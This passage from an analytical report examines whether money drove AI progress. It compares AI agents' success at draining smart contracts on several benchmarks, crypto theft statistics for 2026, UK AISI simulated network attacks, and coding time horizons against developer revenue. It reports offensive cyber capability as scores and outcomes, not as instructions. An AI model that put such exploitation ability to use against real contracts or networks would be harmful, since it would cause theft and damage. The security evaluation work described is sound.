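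Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process or write for a successful attack fell by 70%, so an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successes for the same money. If the cost of unsuccessful searches fell as much, the whole scan would cost about $1,000. But rival thieves and defenders benefit from the same reduction. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that costs $2.31 per 10,000 lines of code and would have ranked 19th among 548 human entrants in past auditing contests. A human audit of a medium-sized project costs $70,000 to $150,000 or more. If developers routinely run cheap scans before publishing a contract, attackers who run the same scans afterwards will find much less.

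### EVMbench and its critics

OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, published a second benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. Most of the flaws it tests come from public contests in which auditors compete to find problems in a contract's code. Agents had to find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, or use them to drain its funds. On the draining task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Early coverage, such as The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*, gave the scores as 72.2% and 31.9%. OpenAI now counts 117 flaws, while the first reports gave 120.

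Paradigm's Alpin Yukseloglu said that the best models could exploit less than 20% of the critical flaws when work on the benchmark began, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*. At launch, agents scored lower at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws and GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5%. OpenAI explains that draining funds has an explicit goal, so the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. An agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after the first one because it gets no sign that there are more. This suggests that a clear signal of success helps even when the money at stake is the same, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

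OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, criticised the data for contamination and for including flaws that don't exist. The benchmark draws mostly on public audits from 2024 and 2025, and the training data of the leading models extended to between May and August 2025, so it probably included some of the audit reports. OpenZeppelin's researchers checked only part of the benchmark and concluded that at least four of its high-severity flaws could not be exploited in practice. Contamination raises scores, while an invalid flaw lowers the score of an agent that correctly ignores it. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but its objections are specific enough for others to check.

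*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) avoided contamination by using 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, by which time developers had released or were just releasing all the models tested. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade (65%). Five agents then tried to carry out each theft on a copy of the blockchain, with up to six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. On the older EVMbench tasks, the best agent in the same study scored 61.1%.

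Peng and colleagues conclude that EVMbench was wrong to treat finding flaws as the main obstacle. Agents often spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, gave up after repeated failures, or could not put together all the steps a theft required. Two engineers at the investment firm a16z described a similar result in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*, their AI system always found the flaw but could not design a complete, profitable theft.

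This result is harder to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where older models succeeded on more than half of the thefts that were new to them. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent up to eight attempts, which can explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 65% of its contracts, which implies a success rate of at least 12% per attempt if the attempts were independent. At that rate, 110 attempts should have produced about 13 successes. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. In SCONE-bench, the agents started with the code, the contract's balances and a very large sum in simulated currency. Those in the re-evaluation had to gather the information and prepare the funds themselves. Peng and colleagues also warn that 22 incidents are few, that they ran most tests only once, and that some failures may have been technical. The lack of successes shows that agents were unreliable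 under realistic conditions in early 2026, but not that they were incapable of theft.

### Later models

Huang and colleagues published results for newer models in June 2026. Their benchmark scores an agent on the share of the original thief's profit that it reproduces. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7% over 200 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 42.3%, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in total, at a cost of $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million, at a cost of 37 cents per case.

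These sums are a poor guide to what a thief could earn. Every case had a known flaw, and the researchers told the agents what kind of flaw it was and which part of the code contained it. The agents could also check the profit from each attempt and try again for up to half an hour. When the agents had to find the flaw themselves, the best one identified it in only 37.5% of cases.

The dollar totals are as erratic here as in SCONE-bench. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same average score, 43.3% and 43.7%, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much money, $57.4 million against $25.3 million. GPT-5.5 probably did better on a few very large cases, so measuring capability by money alone would overstate the improvement.

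Huang and colleagues also compared older thefts with 86 from January 2025 onward. Claude Opus 4.7's score on carrying them out fell only from 44.9% on the older thefts to 38.8% on the later ones. They treat the later thefts as new to all the models, which seems doubtful because OpenZeppelin puts the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models they tested, at May 2025. Some of the 86 thefts may have been in the training data, and the drop on thefts that weren't could be larger.

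### Thefts in 2026

If agents could steal profitably at scale, real thefts should show some sign of it. There were 207 cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier and the most in any six-month period on record, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. But the total stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. The median theft was about $219,000.

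Other security firms count differently. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* gives Blockaid's figures, including a rise from 18 incidents in January to 57 in June. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* gives figures from Immunefi and Quill Audits. Immunefi's totals are identical to TRM's, so the two may not be independent. The Hacken total in the table is the sum of two quarterly figures from Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report*.

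| Firm | Incidents, first half of 2026 | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million |
| Immunefi | 207 | $972 million |
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion |
| Quill Audits (decentralised finance only) | 87 | $935 million |
| Hacken | 67 in the second quarter | $1.25 billion |

The firms agree much more closely on how much money was stolen than on how many thefts there were. A few very large thefts account for most of the money, and every firm counts those, but each has its own rule for counting small ones. For the second quarter alone, TRM counted 123 incidents and Hacken counted 67. A forecaster who wants to know whether attacks have become more common should compare figures from a single firm over time.

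TRM and Hacken also both found that code flaws caused most of the thefts but a small part of the losses. TRM attributes 125 of its 207 incidents to contract flaws. Attacks on infrastructure, meaning the systems and credentials that control the funds, made up about 15% of incidents but 76% of losses. Hacken attributes 44 of 67 incidents in the second quarter to contract flaws, but only about 11% of the losses. The two largest thefts of the half-year, from the trading platform Drift and from KelpDAO, totaled about $577 million, and Hacken says a conventional code audit would have caught neither.

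Hacken counted $263.1 million in losses from contract flaws in the second quarter of 2025 and $87.7 million in the same quarter of 2026, a fall of two-thirds. A single theft of $223 million from the exchange Cetus probably accounts for most of the 2025 figure, and without it losses would have roughly doubled. The fall is therefore weak evidence against AI-assisted theft.

On 29 October, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance, as reported in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers deceived employees, stole credentials and misused one of the company's AI tools. They did not exploit a flaw in a smart contract. Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Khaleej Times'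 *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) calls the theft possibly the largest financial heist ever.

Crypto hack losses in 2026 had reached $8.74 billion by the end of October, from 325 incidents, compared with 120 in the same months of 2025, according to Frances in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*. Without Binance, the total was $2.38 billion, about 5% less than a year earlier. CertiK, another security firm, puts the 2026 total at $9.2 billion. The security firm PeckShield counted 64 major thefts in November, up from 56 in October, according to Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses*.

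### How many thefts involved AI

Nick Carlsen, a TRM Labs investigator who used to work for the FBI, told Bloomberg in May 2026 that he strongly suspected North Korean hackers had used AI to design the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, because of a leap in sophistication. Other researchers pointed to the sudden rise in thefts and said criminals were probably using widely available models to scan contracts for weaknesses. They acknowledged that they rarely have direct evidence of AI use and infer it from how difficult and inventive an attack seems.

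That is weak support for any particular number. The rise in thefts has other possible causes, and TRM's own half-year report attributes it to the growing number of contracts and tokens available to attack. Sophistication is also a poor indicator, because a well-funded group can improve through practice or by hiring better people. Drift said its attackers spent months posing as a trading firm to win the trust of people working on the project. AI may have helped with the planning, but SCONE-bench and EVMbench do not measure that ability.

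The many small thefts fit the benchmarks better. When a scan costs about a dollar, contracts holding a few thousand dollars become worth attacking, so the number of incidents should rise without much change in the total stolen. The 2026 figures, excluding Binance, fit this pattern. But they would look similar if people had published many more badly written contracts, and nobody has a reliable way to tell the two explanations apart.

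### Money as a cause of progress and as a way to measure it

The timing makes it hard to credit the money with AI's rapid progress in 2025. Contracts had held large sums for years, and human thieves responded early on. Immunefi dates the peak in losses from decentralised finance to 2022. AI agents went from completing 2% of the test thefts in late 2024 to 56% about a year later, while the money at stake grew by far less.

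The models were also general-purpose. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains to better tool use, recovery from errors and the ability to carry out long tasks, all of which ordinary programming also requires. None of the benchmark studies describes a leading developer training a model to steal from contracts, and a developer could not legally keep the money if its model did. Legal rewards come from audits and prizes for reporting flaws, and they are small compared with what a leading developer earns from its general models. Criminals may have put a lot of effort into specialised systems, but they don't publish their results, and the benchmark progress came without those systems.

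Money did contribute indirectly. Because the thefts were so costly, security researchers studied them and built a public collection of about 690, with programs that reproduce each one. Both SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench draw on it. Paradigm, which invests in cryptocurrency, helped build EVMbench. The money at stake therefore motivated some of the work that makes this domain easy to test, and developers could use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. If any have, part of the progress would be due to money because it made results easier to check, rather than because developers hoped to profit.

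A better test would compare how quickly agents improve on two sets of programs, one that controls money and one that doesn't, with flaws of similar difficulty and automatic scoring for both. If the rates were equal, the money would not be the cause. None of these benchmarks includes this comparison, because they contain only financial contracts.

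## Finding flaws in ordinary software: attackers, defenders and prizes

Unlike smart contracts, most software holds no money, so a flaw in a web browser or an office network is worth whatever a buyer will pay for it or a criminal can extort with it. The rewards for finding such flaws vary widely, and the largest go to people who break the law. AI's ability to find and exploit them has grown very quickly, but developers probably did most of the training behind that growth for other purposes.

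### Who pays for flaws

Criminals make much of their money from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Little of this is a reward for discovering flaws. Attackers often get in with a stolen password or through a flaw the software's maker has already fixed, and they still have to negotiate, collect the ransom and launder it.

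Brokers buy undisclosed flaws from researchers and sell them, mostly to governments that want to spy on someone. In 2024 a broker called Crowdfense advertised a price of $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone, though outsiders can't tell how often anyone receives it. Software companies compete with the brokers by offering bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws to the maker. Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million in October 2025, before bonuses. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, said it had paid out $81 million in a year.

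Governments have also offered prizes. In 2023 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, with $29.5 million for teams whose systems could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote repairs for 11 such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

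The teams found 37% of the planted flaws in the semifinal and more than three-quarters in the final a year later. The prize clearly attracted effort, since the teams spent two years building these systems. But the systems relied on commercial language models, which improved greatly between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the contest. DARPA's results don't show how much of the gain came from the teams' own engineering.

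### Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests leading models before their release, has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its measures is a time horizon for short, self-contained hacking tasks, set at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on this measure was 16 minutes.

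In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

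The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The newest models exceeded it, but by how much is less certain, because the test has few tasks hard enough to challenge them. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so that results are comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

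AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete many steps in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

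AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they finished. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

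| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

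The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Counting only complete attacks makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends it. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attacks it completes, from 30% to 60%. In real attempts a model can retry a failed step, but the jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy could still come from a much smaller improvement than it suggests.

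The Zero Energy result also has limits as a guide to real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and, for technical reasons, one of the range's standard Windows defences. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff or AI watching for intruders. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they had no passwords. However, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

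The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% for evasion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If that score is a fair guide to avoiding detection, Astra's advantage over Sol would be smaller on a monitored network.

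### Whether developers trained models to hack

Developers give different accounts of how their models learned to hack. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. But OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had directly trained to identify software flaws. Anthropic did some similar work in 2025, when a small team improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and repair flaws while avoiding training that mainly helped attackers.

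These accounts are hard to check. A developer has a reason to describe a dangerous ability as a by-product, and a model "not explicitly trained" for that ability could still have had a lot of practice at debugging. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's first warning about Astra, reports significant advances in coding and cybersecurity together but doesn't say whether one led to the other.

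The rates of progress are better evidence. If the rewards for hacking had been driving progress, hacking should have improved faster than programming in general, but up to February 2026 it improved slightly more slowly. The time horizon for hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, compared with every 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. AISI calculated the software figure, at the same 80% success rate, from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures these time horizons.

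Mythos Preview was far above AISI's hacking trend, but including it in the software figures shortens their doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. Progress in hacking may therefore have become faster than progress in software in the spring of 2026, perhaps because developers had started to train for hacking. This evidence is weak because Mythos Preview had almost reached the top of AISI's test, where small differences in success can change the estimated horizon a great deal.

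The timing also suggests a general cause. According to Clark's *Import AI 452*, Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the time horizon for offensive hacking had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. In late 2024, developers introduced models trained to reason at length, and those models improved at many kinds of task. Ransomware income fell by about a third that year, and neither broker prices nor bounties seem to have risen nearly enough to explain the acceleration.

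Rival developers also reached similar levels at about the same time. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had passed 52.4%. A simpler explanation is that both companies were improving general models that write and run code, though both could have decided to pursue hacking. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly argues that AI abilities tend to expand together with each generation, so a model that is good at finding flaws for defenders can easily find them for attackers.

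Most of the progress in hacking therefore probably spilled over from progress in programming, with some contribution from direct training since 2025. Money still matters, because customers who pay for help with programming also fund the models that learn to hack. But ransomware income and bounty prices would have been the wrong basis for forecasting hacking ability. Results in hacking, as in programming, are also easy to check, for reasons unrelated to the market for either.

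### When defenders have the same models

As with smart contracts, defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI reports that one model found a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' data by combining five steps. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

Defenders may have the advantage in the long run. A program has a finite number of flaws and each repair removes one permanently, so attackers have to keep finding new ones. For small, critical programs, engineers can prove mathematically that certain kinds of flaw are absent.

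That advantage depends on repairs reaching the computers that need them, and they often arrive late. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so. Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five in 2023, according to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. When Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE institute examined 127 home routers in 2020, 46 had received no security update in the past year.

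A rough calculation with the Verizon and Mandiant figures suggests that defenders' speed now matters more than attackers'. If an attack starts after five days and the repair arrives after 32, the system is exposed for 27 days. Making the attacker ten times as fast increases that by only a sixth, to 31.5 days. A defender who becomes ten times as fast finishes the repair in about three days, before the attack starts. This is only an illustration, because the figures cover different sets of flaws, but it helps explain why the NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days. AI can write a repair quickly, but somebody still has to test and install it without disrupting a hospital or a factory.

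Serious incidents in Britain did not increase as the models improved. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it had supported 429 and called 204 nationally significant. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, and attackers usually take time to adopt new tools. Still, a fall of more than half in nationally significant incidents does not fit the idea that attacks increase as models get better at hacking.

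In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap models together with programs that security professionals had built to test their clients' networks. Infrawatch, a security company, found such programs on 8,105 computers (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*). But the NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They mostly looked for leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems.

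These attacks have little to do with the abilities that Zero Energy measures. They show AI making existing methods cheaper, so attackers can try far more targets, which is a gain in deployment more than in capability. Even when officials blame AI, they may reveal little about what it did. After an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November, the prime minister said that AI had enabled it but gave no details of its role (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Other government statements said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI.

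### Restricted access to the strongest models

In 2026, developers restricted their best hacking models instead of selling them to anyone willing to pay, which shows that money did not push only toward release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, largely so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said in its safety report that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, which it defines as the ability, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

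These restrictions probably cost the companies some sales, but they can also benefit them financially. A developer whose model helped someone shut down a hospital could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of large customers. Vetted security firms may also pay well for access that others can't get. A developer can therefore expect to keep much less of a hacking model's value than ransomware income or broker prices would suggest.

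Restrictions limit deployment only temporarily, because other developers publish similar models that anyone can download and modify. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the hacking performance of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In AISI's 2025 tests, such open models had trailed the leading ones by six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to six months, open models will probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, as Haigh expects. Some attackers already buy access to restricted models from illegal resellers.

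### The forecast published with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, appeared in April 2025 with several supporting forecasts. One of these, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted how well the leading American developer's best internal model would hack. Dean used two measures. The first was the score on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking contests, with ten attempts at each. The second was the "hacking horizon", a time horizon measured against a team of five top professionals instead of one person. For both measures, the model must cost no more than the humans.

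| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | | 400 hours | 1 month |

The Cybench forecast was close for 2025 but underestimated progress for 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems tested, with ten attempts at each. By February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost all of them, though with 30 attempts at each.

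Nobody has measured the hacking horizon as Dean defined it, so comparisons are rough. His forecast of 50 minutes for a team of five amounts to about four hours of one person's work. The best result Lyptus Research found was 3.2 hours, from models released in February 2026. Many of the tasks it used came from contests, which Dean considered easier than real hacking. On this evidence, AI was somewhat behind his forecast at the start of 2026.

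It seems to have caught up during the year. Five hours for a team of five is 25 hours of work, and by the spring the newer version of Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones, an attack that would take a human 20 hours, more than half the time. That is one test, with a planted route and no defenders. Zero Energy is closer to the kind of task Dean had in mind, and the Astra models solved it every time, but AISI hasn't estimated how long it would take a human. Dean's forecast for December 2026 was probably about right, and may have been too low.

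Dean's forecast for 2027 is much bolder and would require the horizon to double every few weeks. He assumed that AI would soon automate much of AI research and that hacking would improve along with it. For the earlier period, he extended the trend in Cybench scores and converted the results into hours. Neither method uses ransomware income, broker prices or any other measure of what hacking pays, yet the forecast was roughly right about the first twenty months.

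## Writing software: the domain with the most paying customers

If AI's hacking ability came mostly from its ability to program, we also need to explain why it got so good at programming. Software is the best case for the claim that money speeds up AI progress. Customers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI models, and programming is one of the main uses. AI developers have bought large numbers of coding tasks to train their models on, and the length of programming task that AI can complete has doubled every few months. But it is uncertain whether the money came before the progress, and whether AI would have improved as quickly at code without it.

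### What customers pay

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Auditors have to check the annual figures in a prospectus, but not the part-year figures. The table's annual revenue figures for Anthropic are from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and its 2026 revenue is from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

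OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its own shares, so it hasn't had to publish similar accounts. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* gives its 2024 revenue and DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue, but neither figure is audited. The only figure for 2026 is a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Axios reported it in September, citing unnamed sources.

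| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 2026 | $33.24 billion in nine months (unaudited) | run rate near $70 billion |

Accounting choices also affect comparisons between AI companies. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the seller's share as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

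None of these figures separates programming from other uses. The closest substitute is revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its run rate passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. An outside tracker cited in 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* (2026) put it at about $15.1 billion on 10 August, though growth had slowed sharply by then. Based on Anthropic's total revenue in the same quarters, Claude Code would account for about 13% of the business in February and 22% in August. These shares are rough because all the run rates are unaudited.

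Programming's real share is probably higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools. Головне в Україні's *Бум вайб-кодінгу допоміг розробнику Claude збільшити квартальну виручку у 14 разів*, citing Bloomberg, lists the boom in AI programming as one of the main reasons for Anthropic's growth in the second quarter of 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Meta's engineers took up Claude Code at the start of the year, and the company then projected that it might spend up to $10 billion a year on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*.

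This is far above Christiano's 2021 forecast for OpenAI's Codex. Even a starting point of $10 million a year would reach only $320 million after five annual doublings, and the August estimate for Claude Code is 47 times that. He was forecasting a different company's product, but the error is large enough to count against his view that AI profits would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable a few years before. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but he named coding assistants as a business where income might jump.

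Revenue overstates the financial stake. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, after paying for computing power and research. Competition has also driven down the price of processing text, which fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, and models that anyone can download trail the best paid models by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Investors still expect large profits eventually, since in November they paid a price that valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. That expectation is a better measure of the financial stake than revenue or current profit, but it covers everything Anthropic may sell, not only coding.

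### Spending on training tasks

Developers train models to program partly in reinforcement learning environments, which combine tasks, the tools to attempt them and a way to score the results. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite the report in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which draws on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and the companies that supply them.

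Actual spending may have been much lower. The venture capital firm Wing estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments and paid suppliers something like tens of millions of dollars a year for them. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic may have spent less than it discussed, and the larger figure could include other kinds of task and work by its own staff. Anthropic spent much more on computing power, about $7.3 billion in 2025, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to training models on code.

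Suppliers' revenues don't show coding's share either, because the two large suppliers below sell data for many purposes. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion for Scale AI, which sold training data to all the leading developers. Its competitor Surge earned $1.2 billion that year, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Mechanize, a start-up focused on a small number of detailed coding environments, offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000 and was reportedly working with Anthropic. It must expect its customers to value good coding tasks very highly to offer that much.

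The order in which developers bought tasks is more informative. Barber and Denain report that developers bought mathematics and coding tasks first, and that demand later grew quickly for ordinary business tasks, such as updating customer records, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. ForkLog's *Office AI* also describes OpenAI and Anthropic training agents in simulated office programs. Neither source gives separate figures for finance or law.

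Developers started with mathematics, which few customers pay for, so financial reward alone is unlikely to explain their choice. Mathematics and coding are both easy to score automatically, which probably mattered at least as much as their commercial value. The later move into office work fits the financial explanation better, because office tasks are harder to score but have many more potential customers.

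### How fast coding ability has grown

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress in software. METR times skilled programmers on its tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model doesn't reliably complete every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

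In January 2026 METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It would grow about 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest, so a forecast depends heavily on its starting date. It also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old tasks the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when it changed the test.

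The measurements are least certain for the best models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake, and its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

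METR also warns against treating a horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it explains that each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR timed knew no more about the project than a new employee would, so an experienced programmer may finish the same work faster. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

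Another well-known test, SWE-bench Verified, is no longer reliable. It has 500 problems from public software projects, each with tests to check the repair. An audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. Of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. A score above roughly 84% may therefore reflect memorized answers rather than better coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer reports scores on the test. METR's horizons come from other tasks, so these faults don't affect them.

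### Whether revenue came before coding ability

If revenue paid for the progress, the revenue should have come first. The table compares METR's horizons with Anthropic's quarterly revenue at the time of each release. Some revenue figures are averages, and some are calculated from the statement in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024.

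| Model and release date | Time horizon | Anthropic's quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | about $10 million |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 minutes | about $60 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | $376 million |
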